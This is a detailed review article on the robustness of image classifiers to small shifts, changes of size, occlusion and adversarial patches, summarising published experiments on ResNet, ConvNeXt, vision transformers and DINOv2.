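Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photos, moved each by one pixel and counted how often the predicted label changed. Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, they didn't search for a damaging shift. When they cropped the photos as in training, the label changed for 6% of them in one public version of ResNet-50 and 14% in another. When they shrank each photo to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background, the figures rose to 20% and 29%. Enlarging the small photo from 100 to 101 pixels, without moving it, was about as harmful as a shift.

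Networks trained on random crops, which show the same photo at many slightly different positions, can still be unstable under one-pixel shifts. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the photographs. Nearly every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier is a close-up with the face in the middle, so a network can fit all of them while being stable only for terriers of roughly that size and position. To test this, they measured how closely the features of each test photo resembled those of its ten nearest training photos. The one-pixel failure rate was close to zero for the most typical photos and near 30% for the least typical, even with ordinary crops.

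Removing the strides solves the problem. On small CIFAR-10 images, a network without strides was exactly invariant to shifts and about as accurate (around 80%) as one with them. On full-size photos the extra computation makes this impractical, so later work kept the strides and tried to prevent the sensitivity they cause.

### Blurring, choosing the grid and removing aliasing

Zhang uses the textbook method of blurring before sampling. He replaces max-pooling with a maximum at every position, then a blur, then the stride. In the example, a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original row and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. The values still differ, but both rows now average 0.75.

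On ImageNet the strongest blur raised ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6. Accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points depending on the blur, although blurring discards detail. Zhang also tested short clips in which a photo gradually tilts, changes size or becomes noisier. ResNet-50's label changed between consecutive frames 7.9% of the time without the blur and 6.9% with it.

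The improvement is partial because of the nonlinear steps between convolutions, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss blurred a single bright point and the same point shifted by one position, then kept every second value. The results were 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0, which both add up to 8. A threshold at 5 removes every value from the first list but leaves one in the second, so the totals differ again. On photos shrunk and placed on black, Zhang's networks still changed their label after a one-pixel shift about 15% of the time.

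Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, changed which positions are kept and left the values unblurred. In two dimensions, a stride of 2 can keep any of four interleaved grids, and an ordinary layer always keeps the same one. Their layer, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), keeps the grid whose values have the largest sum of squares. In the one-dimensional example, the choice is between 0 1 0 1, with a sum of 2, and 1 1 1 1, with a sum of 4. Shifting the row swaps the two grids, but the layer still picks 1 1 1 1. The two outputs are then identical up to a shift, and remain so after a threshold is applied.

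On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with APS gave the same label 100% of the time after random shifts of up to 32 pixels, compared with 80.4% for the ordinary network and 87.9% for the one with the strongest blur. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. This invariance comes from the architecture, so it held before training and on upside-down images, where the consistency of networks with blur and of networks trained on shifted images dropped below 90%.

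All these figures are for wrap-around shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. When Chaman and Dokmanić shifted a crop window over CIFAR-10 images padded with black, the consistency of APS fell to between 92.5% and 95.2%, depending on the network. Ordinary networks scored between 88.9% and 91.4%.

APS also handles only whole-pixel shifts, and a moving camera rarely shifts the scene by a whole number of pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) therefore removed aliasing from every layer of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Before each stride, a filter removes all variation too fast for the coarser grid. A nonlinear function with a sharp corner, like the ReLU, creates arbitrarily fast variation that no finite grid can hold, so the researchers replaced the network's nonlinear function with a polynomial, $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$. Squaring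 a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so the network can move to a finer grid, apply the polynomial, filter the result and return to the original grid without aliasing.

The network gave the same label after every half-pixel wrap-around shift, and its feature maps moved with the image. The feature maps of ordinary ConvNeXt and the APS version differed by more than 50% on average after a half-pixel shift, even when the researchers put them on a common scale.

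### Patches and position codes

A vision transformer downsamples an image once, with a very large stride. Cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turning each into a vector is equivalent to a convolution with a 16-pixel window and a stride of 16. A one-pixel shift moves one column of pixels out of every patch and another in, so all 196 vectors of a 224-by-224 image change. A shift of exactly 16 pixels keeps the contents of the patches intact but gives each the position code of the neighbouring patch.

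In some models, the position codes leave a trace in the final features. *What DINO saw* tests for this with a linear readout trained to predict a patch's coordinates from its output vector. It uses microscope images with nearly uniform texture, so their content gives little clue to position. The readout explained 86% of the variation in position for a small DINOv2 and 97% for DINOv3, and 89% and 98% on pure noise. For four transformers trained on labels or captions, it explained between 7% and 21% on the microscope images. The DINO models therefore give identical texture measurably different vectors on the left and right of a picture.

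Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, extended the alias-free approach to transformers. They replaced the patch cutter with a short stack of filtered convolutions, dropped the position codes and used a different form of attention:

$$\text{output} = Q\, f(K^\top V).$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables computed from the patch vectors, with one row per patch, and $f$ is any function. Multiplying $K^\top$ by $V$ adds up contributions from all patches, so the product stays the same under a wrap-around shift, even by a fraction of a patch. The output moves with the image because the rows of $Q$ do. Ordinary attention applies a nonlinear function to a score for every pair of patches, which breaks this property for fractional shifts.

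The table sets the two alias-free networks beside their ordinary and APS versions, tested on ImageNet with wrap-around shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt, APS | 82.1% | 100% | 93.2% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 418 hours |
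| XCiT transformer, ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| XCiT transformer, APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| XCiT transformer, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The main drawback of the alias-free networks is that they need more computation. They took five to seven times as long to train as the ordinary ones, and the alias-free ConvNeXt needed 9.2 milliseconds per image at test time, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version.

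### When the camera moves

When a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the picture and a new strip enters on the other side. This differs from a wrap-around shift, except in special cases such as an object on a plain background or a 360° panorama. Shifman and Weiss imitated camera movement by resizing each photo to 256 by 256 pixels, taking a 224 by 224 crop and moving the crop window. They used 1,000 ImageNet photos in which the object stays in view in every crop.

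For each photo, the researchers tested whether any shift of a given size could change the network's label, whether right or wrong. They also tested whether such a shift could change which of 1,300 images was the photo's nearest neighbour in feature space.

| Model | Accuracy | Label survives worst 1-pixel shift | Neighbour survives worst 1-pixel shift | Neighbour survives worst shift of up to 9 pixels |
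|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 86% | 46% | 10% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83% | 94% | 66% | 29% |
| DINOv2 | 84% | 93% | 62% | 27% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 75% | 97% | 90% | 55% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82% | 99% | 95% | 63% |

DINOv2 kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift for about 93% of the photos, but kept its nearest neighbour for only about 62%. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class as the photo, so a golf ball's neighbour is always another golf ball. The 62% figure therefore measures how stable the representation is at a finer level than the label, not classification error. Some of the changes may have occurred because two images were almost equally close and a tiny movement of the feature vector swapped them. The test records only which image came first, not how far the vector moved.

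Training on very large collections of images didn't remove the problem. The large ConvNeXt, trained only on ImageNet, did slightly better than DINOv2 on every shift measure in the table. The alias-free ConvNeXt did better still. It is exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts, but a realistic one-pixel shift changed its nearest neighbour for one photo in ten. Michaeli and colleagues had found the same pattern in their own test. When they moved the crop by up to 10 pixels, their network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than ordinary ConvNeXt's, but the network was no longer invariant.

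### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Before classifying, a program scores every 140 by 140 crop of the 224 by 224 image with a fixed formula and passes only the winner to the network. The formula needn't find the object, but it must always give the same pixels the same score. One version multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after a division. After a small camera movement, most crops still exist, pixel for pixel, at a slightly different place. If the same crop wins both times, the network receives an identical input and returns an identical feature vector, so the image's label and nearest neighbour both stay the same.

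The guarantee comes from counting. For an image $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the shifted versions together contain $(n-k+1+2\Delta)^2$ different crops, of which $(n-k+1-2\Delta)^2$ appear in every version. If the best score is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance that no shift can change the output is at least

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

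With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and $\Delta = 1$, the bound is $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, it drops to 42%. The bound describes a share of images under an assumption about the scores, so it is weaker than a certificate for a single photo. Measured results were better than the bound because a good network often gives the same answer for two different crops.

A 140-pixel crop keeps only 39% of the picture, which lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points for DINOv2 and about 5 points for the large ConvNeXt. Smaller crops would strengthen the guarantee but lower accuracy further. The published method covers only whole-pixel shifts.

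### Why size is a separate problem

These repairs target shifts, which only move values along the grid. Scaling, like rotation, changes the values themselves, so the repairs don't guarantee stable predictions when an object changes size. However, Zhang found that blurring made networks somewhat more stable under scaling too.

An object's size also affects how much of the receptive field it fills. A bird 64 pixels wide spans about two of ResNet-50's cells in each direction, so it covers roughly 4 of the 49 cells. Those cells also respond to the surroundings, and the final average mixes them with 45 cells of background. If the bird is 400 pixels wide in a larger input, a cell may pick up an eye or some feathers with little influence from the bird's outline, because each cell responds mainly to the centre of its receptive field.

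Networks have to learn to handle size from examples, and standard practice gives them examples of the wrong size. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, traced this to how software prepares images. In training, it picks a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the photo's area and stretches it to 224 by 224 pixels, which enlarges the object. In testing, it resizes the whole photo to about 256 pixels and cuts out the middle 224. If $\sigma$ is the width of the training region as a fraction of the photo's width, the same object's sizes in testing and training are related by

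$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}.$$

The fraction $\sigma$ ranges from 0.28 to 1, and the ratio averages about 0.80. Objects therefore look about a fifth smaller on average in testing than in training, and sometimes only a third as large.

The simple cure is to feed the network larger test images. Touvron and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels.

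| Test image width | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 29.4% |
| 128 pixels | 65.4% |
| 224 pixels (as in training) | 77.0% |
| 256 pixels | 78.0% |
| 288 pixels | 78.4% |
| 320 pixels | 78.3% |
| 384 pixels | 77.7% |
| 448 pixels | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, close to the 280 that would cancel a ratio of 0.80. Above that size, a different effect dominates. A 448-pixel image gives a feature map of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, and averaging over four times as many cells yields more even values than those the last layer was trained on. At 64 pixels the map has 2 by 2 cells, and the share of zeros among the averages rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. Small images also lose detail, so the 29.4% reflects both a failure to cope with size and a loss of information. The one-pixel enlargement that Azulay and Weiss tested involves no such loss.

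Touvron and colleagues then retrained only the last classifying layer and the normalisation step before average pooling, using images of the test size. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels and adapted to 320 reached 79.8% accuracy. One trained at just 128 pixels reached 77.1% after the same kind of adaptation, level with the ordinary network trained at 224.

### Object size in larger and newer models

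In the pose study by Abbas and Deny, shrinking or enlarging an upright object on a plain grey background cut accuracy severely for most of the 38 networks, but only slightly for the best ones. Changing the size did more harm when the object was also rotated about three axes. Accuracy then fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with upright objects of normal size, and the best network labelled 75% of the images correctly. The smallest and largest losses were both well above those from rotation about a single axis.

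Pretrained backbones can cope with a moderate enlargement, and position codes seem to help. *What DINO saw* compares features for one photo at 518 and 1,246 pixels. With DINOv2 and DINOv3, patches on the same object, such as a dog's head, kept similar features at the larger size. In a version of DINOv2 retrained with a weaker position signal, which had much less of the left-to-right bias described above, the features drifted towards local colour and texture. They drifted further in a version with no position signal. This is a visual comparison of a single photo, but it suggests a possible trade-off, in which the signal that ties features to a place in the frame also helps the model treat a large object as one thing.

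*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that take both images and text on 1,200 questions, with each question's image shown at twelve sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer side. Between the smallest and largest size, accuracy rose from 42% to 57% for GPT-4o, from 42% to 60% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 36% to 60% for Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the gain came by 560 pixels, about 69% of it for GPT-4o and 94% for Gemini. Above that size, Gemini stayed between 58% and 60%, while GPT-4o kept improving slowly. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the figures describe systems from 2024 and 2025, not current ones.

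Some questions involve reading text and charts, where a small image lacks the necessary information, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure sensitivity to size alone. Comparing model designs is more informative, because every model received the same images. Qwen2.5-VL, which processes an image at its original size, gained 24 points from the smallest to the largest version. LLaVA-OneVision, which cuts large images into tiles and adds a reduced copy of the whole, gained 12. It did better than Qwen2.5-VL on the smallest images and worse on the largest. Li and colleagues also found that further training on a balanced mix of image sizes made a model's accuracy steadier across sizes, including on data unlike its training set.

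## Objects partly hidden from view

An occluder replaces some of an object's pixels, while rotations, shifts and changes of size move or resample them. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) attribute errors under occlusion both to the loss of evidence in the hidden part and to evidence added by the occluder, which can point to a wrong class.

### Lost evidence and misleading evidence

In a network that ends with global average pooling, the two harms can be counted separately. The last layer multiplies the averaged feature vector by a list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$. Multiplying first and averaging afterwards gives the same result, so the class score is an average of scores from the $N$ cells:

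$$s_c = w_c\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c\cdot z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector in cell $i$, and the formula leaves out a constant. In an invented example, the feature map has 16 cells and a goldfinch fills eight of them. Each bird cell gives 4 points to "goldfinch" and none to "umbrella", while each background cell gives 1 point to "umbrella". An occluder then covers four bird cells. A blank occluder gives no points to either class, while an umbrella gives 6 points per covered cell to "umbrella".

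| | Goldfinch score | Umbrella score | Goldfinch's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in full view | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Blank occluder | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Umbrella as occluder | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Both occluders lower the goldfinch's score by one point because they hide four cells of evidence. The umbrella's own pattern also adds 1.5 points to the umbrella score, which changes the answer. A blank occluder would have to cover six of the eight bird cells to produce a tie, but an umbrella wins by covering only three.

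The example treats the cells as independent, but in ResNet-50 each cell can depend on every pixel, so an occluder also changes the vectors of cells over the visible part of the object. Xiao, Kortylewski and colleagues (2019), in *TDAPNet*, call this contamination of the nearby features.

Gijzen and colleagues measured how the occluder's pattern affected a DINOv2 backbone they had fine-tuned to distinguish 196 types of car. They covered parts of the test photos with plain grey or with cut-outs of foliage, rubble or smoke. For the same covered area, foliage and rubble lowered accuracy far more than grey did, and smoke did less harm than either. Under grey, the regions that most influenced the network stayed on the visible parts of the car. Under foliage and rubble, they often moved to the occluder.

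Their remedy finds the occluder by comparing the photo's patches with patches from clean car photos, and paints it grey. It then estimates how much is hidden and picks a classifier trained for that amount. The area under its curve of accuracy against occlusion was 23.7 points higher than that of a classifier trained on clean photos, and 18.5 points higher than that of one trained on photos with foliage. The method's main weakness is finding the occluder, especially a large one. When the occluder covered 20% of the image, the method scored about 95 out of 100 at separating occluder pixels from the rest. At 80%, it scored 67 for foliage and 58 for rubble, where guessing scores 50.

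### Black squares are not neutral

Experimenters often cover parts of a photo with black or grey squares to study the effect of lost evidence alone, but the squares can themselves mislead a classifier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photos and found that ResNet-50's answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photo with scattered black squares does look somewhat like a crossword. Once the squares covered a quarter of the image, most of the new labels were unrelated to the original ones.

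The colour of the covering also affects recognition. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid horizontal bars over 80 ImageNet photos, covering half the area. The bars were black, a colour from the object or a colour from its surroundings. The 165 participants viewed a covered photo for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with bars in the object's colour and 85.5% with bars in a colour from the surroundings. Among the three bar types, only the difference between black and the surroundings' colour was statistically reliable.

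Unlike people, older convolutional networks did worst with black bars and best with scene-coloured ones. Two of the three transformers resembled people, though the effect was small. A test that uses only black bars therefore puts older convolutional networks at a greater disadvantage than one that uses coloured bars.

### Why transformers tolerate missing patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues popularized the dropped-patch test in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). They divided each ImageNet photo into 196 patches and set a random selection to zero. With half the patches removed, the small transformer DeiT-S still labelled 70% of photos correctly. ResNet-50, which has about as many weights, scored 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A larger transformer scored 37% with 90% of the patches removed.

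Much of the difference probably comes from how the two designs combine information. A convolution applies the same weights whatever the image contains, and the borders of the blank squares trigger its edge detectors. Attention can give blank patches almost no weight because it converts match scores into weights with an exponential function. A blank patch that scores 4 points lower than a visible one gets $e^{-4}$, or about 1/55, of its weight. With that gap, if half the patches are blank, they receive 1.8% of the total weight, compared with 50% under plain averaging.

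The measurements by Naseer and colleagues fit this explanation. Early layers attended to the whole image, but later layers attended mostly to the visible patches. With half the patches removed, the final features of the transformer DeiT-B had a correlation of 0.77 with those of the intact photo, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50.

A transformer can also leave out the vectors of hidden patches, which a convolutional network can't do because its windows need a complete grid. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original label or switched to a related one.

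Training also contributes, since DeiT is usually trained on images that combine pieces of different photos. *MergeMix* (2025) trained DeiT-S without this mixing. The model's accuracy fell from 75.5% on full photos to 67.9% with half the content hidden, so mixing doesn't explain most of the tolerance.

Most real occluders have shapes and textures that dropped patches lack. Dropped patches also suit transformers unusually well, because every patch is either intact or entirely blank. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer that applies attention within local windows. One test pasted objects from outside ImageNet's classes, such as drones and popcorn, over 10% to 30% of each photo. Another used photographs of household objects placed behind red or blue wooden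 blocks and cardboard, and counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

| Network | Unmodified ImageNet photos | Pasted objects | Real photographs (top five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 82.1% | 47.6% | 40.4% |
| Swin, tiny | 81.2% | 56.5% | 41.9% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 83.1% | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| Swin, small | 83.2% | 60.4% | 44.3% |

Swin led by 9 to 11 points when the occluders were pasted objects. In the real photographs, the tiny Swin led by 1.5 points and the small one trailed by 4.1. The real occluders were plain blocks with little texture, so they may have added fewer misleading features for attention to suppress.

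### People and networks on the same pictures

Early comparisons found that people recognised partly hidden objects much better than image classifiers did. For *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted two to four objects, such as animals or furniture, over each of 500 vehicles, usually hiding 60% to 80% of the vehicle. People scored 93.3%, while three convolutional networks scored between 50.0% and 62.6%, down from 90% to 95% on the same vehicles in full view.

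The human figure is probably too high. Participants typed the vehicle's name freely, and the researchers excluded about a fifth of the responses because they matched either none of the five vehicle classes or more than one. Even allowing for this, the networks did far worse than the participants.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the features an occluder activates. Units that respond to fur may fire when a cat covers a car, while a plain mask activates fewer misleading units. They also tested an existing memory network that restores damaged feature patterns, which raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind plain masks. With real objects as occluders, AlexNet with the memory network scored 46.0%, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary AlexNet.

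*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (2024) introduces the Image Recognition Under Occlusion benchmark (IRUO), which tests newer networks on naturally occurring occlusion. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues built it by cropping about 88,000 images of objects in 23 classes, mostly animals, from video frames. The videos came with labels for three levels of occlusion: none, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden. They fine-tuned 14 combinations of network and training method on unoccluded images only, and no object appeared in both training and test images.

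Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a subset of 552, which had eight images per class at each level and excluded small and blurred crops. The researchers removed the two people who did worst relative to others who had labelled the same images.

| Accuracy on the human subset | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
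| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT with CutMix | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

The best network trailed people by 2.5 points on partly hidden objects and 2.8 on mostly hidden ones. Each level of occlusion has 184 images, so a gap of 2.8 points is about five images, too few to say how far behind the network is. CompositionalNet, a network designed to discount objects that block the view, did worst.

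Swin with Mixup scored 59.7% on the full test set when more than half of the object was hidden, compared with 77.2% on the human subset. Small size and blur probably account for part of the difference, so the near-tie with people applies to clear, fairly large crops.

Kassaw and colleagues also added artificial occluders to the unoccluded images of the full set. The table gives accuracy when more than half of the object was hidden.

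| Network | Nothing hidden | Real occluders | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 with CutMix | 78.5% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% |

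DeiT correctly classified 75% of objects behind black boxes but only 36% of those behind zebra-print boxes, a difference due mainly to the pattern. Swin's accuracy was nearly the same for both. Results for real and artificial occluders are harder to compare, because the images with real occluders come from different video frames, which may also be more crowded.

Kassaw and colleagues found that the ranking of the 14 set-ups agreed across occluder types far more than expected by chance. They conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable, though not exact, substitute for real ones when ranking networks. The ordinary ViT is a clear exception, ranking eighth with real occluders that hid up to half the object and last with every artificial kind.

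Transformers also have a smaller advantage with real occluders than with dropped patches. Swin led ResNet-50 by 9.8 points on unoccluded images and by 12.6 points when objects were mostly hidden, far less than the gap of about 70 points between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with dropped patches. All the networks lost accuracy at roughly the same rate as more of the object was hidden, so a network's accuracy on visible objects was a good guide to its rank on hidden ones.

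People may also use the occluder to help recognise what is behind it. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) found that a feedforward network, which passes the image through its layers once, matched people only when nothing was hidden. A recurrent network, which processes its own output repeatedly, also matched them under occlusion.

In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) trained 23 networks on images of two overlapping clothing items, with 50% to 75% of the back item hidden. Recurrent networks used the identity of the front item to work out the one behind, because features that belong to the known front item no longer need another explanation. Kang and colleagues also found signs of the same process in people. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent one,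 so recurrence isn't essential for high accuracy.

### Leaves, fences and snow

How finely the hidden area is divided matters more than its total size. Changing 1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image, scattered at random, alters at least one pixel in about 92% of a transformer's 16 by 16 patches, since the chance that all 256 pixels in a patch stay unchanged is $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%. A solid square of the same area overlaps at most nine of the 196 patches.

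Kassaw and colleagues tested this on Swin and a new group of people, using solid grey boxes, grids and slanted lines. Swin's performance was close to people's when boxes hid most of the object, but fell well behind with grids and lines. Squares of 4 pixels or less also widened the gap more than squares of 8 or 16 pixels. Swin's patches are 4 pixels wide, so a larger square is more likely to cover whole patches and leave others uncovered. Only five people took part in each of these experiments.

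Larger and newer backbones show the same weakness. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP-style models, which learn from images paired with captions, on 18 types of vehicle. The paper averaged each model's accuracy over every level of coverage from 0% to 100% and divided by its accuracy on clean photos. By this measure, one model with 320 million weights kept 60% of its accuracy under snow-like grey dots and 81% under wide vertical bars. The largest model, with 1.88 billion weights, kept 71% under the dots and 84% under the bars.

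Transformers again had an advantage, mainly with fine occluders. A convolutional CLIP model and a transformer were equally accurate on clean images, but under the dots the transformer kept 60% of that accuracy and the convolutional model kept 38%. When a wide blackout moved across the image, the transformer kept 75% and the convolutional model 72%.

Training only a new classifying layer on frozen features raised one model's accuracy on clean images from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share of its clean accuracy that it kept when dots covered part of the image fell from 54% to 36%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced that share only to 44.5%.

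Recognising a partly hidden object also differs from reasoning about what hides it. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 vision-language models on questions about occlusion. People did far better than the models, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning closed the gap.

A single photo taken through dense foliage may show too little of an object for any classifier to recognize it, but video can recover more. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) shift the frames so that a moving object stays in one place, then average them. This makes the object clearer and blurs the leaves. The method searches for the shifts that give the averaged image the highest contrast.

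In simulated sequences of about 26 frames, each with 90% of the object hidden, 84% of the object was visible in at least one frame. Giving a standard classifier the average of the frames cut its error rate by 68%. The method assumes nearly steady sideways motion, so it recovers hidden parts of the object only when the object and the occluder move relative to each other.

### Training with pieces missing

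A network trained on whole objects can rely on one easy detail, such as a cat's face, and learn little about the body. Cutout counters this by blanking out a random square in each training image and keeping the label. Random erasing works in a similar way, usually filling a random rectangle with random values. CutMix pastes in a rectangle from another training image and divides the label by area:

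$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x_A + m\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = (1-r)\,y_A + r\,y_B$$

The mask $m$ marks the pasted region, as in the occlusion formula of the first section, and $r$ is the fraction of the image that the region covers. If a piece of a cat photo covers 30% of a dog photo, the target is 70% dog and 30% cat. Mixup instead blends two whole images pixel by pixel.

These methods help most against the kinds of occlusion they resemble. *CutMix* (2019) reports large gains for Cutout and CutMix on images with a blank centre or blank borders, and only slight gains for Mixup. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although its training images contained no blank regions. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) suggests that earlier work on simulated occlusion found little benefit because ordinary test sets contain few occluded objects, so handling occlusion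 better doesn't raise the score.

Mixing training images also raises accuracy on full photos, which accounts for part of its gain on occluded ones. In *MergeMix*'s tests of DeiT-S, CutMix raised accuracy by 4.7 points on full photos, 5.0 with half the content hidden and 5.6 with 90% hidden. Mixup raised it by 3.3 points on full photos and 3.9 with half hidden, but lowered it by one point with 90% hidden.

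Gains on artificial occluders often fail to carry over to real ones. In IRUO, CutMix raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy on objects mostly hidden by zebra-print boxes from 26.7% to 48.4%, but with real occluders its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 48.0%. Lee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt with Patch Mixing, which pastes many small patches from a second image into the training image instead of one rectangle. ConvNeXt then matched a Swin trained without it in tests with patches from other photos. But in tests with pasted objects, the tiny ConvNeXt improved only from 47.6% to 48.9%, far below Swin's 56.5%. Swin gained little from Patch Mixing on most tests.

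Even a change in the colour of the squares covering an image reduces the benefit of training with such squares. King and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with black Cutout squares and tested it on images partly covered by squares whose colours came from the image. Its accuracy was 0.7 points higher than that of a model trained without Cutout. Training with coloured squares raised accuracy by 4.1 points.

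The amount of the image hidden in training also matters. Gijzen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of classifiers on images with grey regions covering anywhere from none of the image up to a maximum set for each classifier. Each did best on test images with about as much hidden as its training maximum, and no classifier was best at every level of coverage.

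## Adversarial patches and other localised noise

An attacker who chooses the covering pixels can change a classifier's output with a much smaller region than a chance obstruction, such as a branch or a fence, would need. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table that held a banana and a notebook. VGG16, a convolutional network, classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

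### One patch for every photo

Most earlier attacks worked out a separate change for each photo. Brown and colleagues looked for a single patch that would work on any photo, wherever it landed:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch and $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. $A$ rotates or resizes the patch according to $t$ and pastes it into photo $x$ at location $l$. This is the masking formula from the first section, where $l$ and $t$ determine the mask and the patch is the new content. $\Pr(\hat y \mid \cdot)$ is the classifier's probability for $\hat y$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a collection of photos $X$, a range of sizes and angles $T$ and the possible positions $L$, and $\arg\max_p$ picks the patch with the highest average.

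A patch that relied on one background or one corner of the frame would do badly on most draws, which would lower its average. Because the objective uses the logarithm of the target's probability, raising that probability on one photo from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 to the sum, but raising it from 50% to 99% adds only 0.7. The objective therefore favours a patch that works on difficult photos over one that is extremely confident on easy ones.

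Brown and colleagues optimised one patch against five ImageNet networks and pasted it at random positions on 400 photos for each patch size. It fooled the networks far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. A patch optimised against only four of the networks could also fool the fifth, but had to be larger. On a phone app that the researchers hadn't optimised for, the patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the frame. The patch kept much of its effect when they disguised it as a tie-dyed peace sign. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, conclude that most efforts to make patches less conspicuous weaken them.

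### Smaller regions and single pixels

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) estimate in *LaVAN* that the toaster patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of tests, and the disguised patch about 35%. Their own noise covered 2% of the image, a 42×42-pixel square in a 299×299-pixel photo, and did not overlap the main object.

In their first experiment, Karmon and colleagues optimised each patch of noise for one photo and one position near a corner. The network, Inception v3, gave the attacker's chosen class in 91% of cases. The noise could take values outside the range of a real image, which they compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Moving the noise by a single pixel brought back the network's original answer with high confidence.

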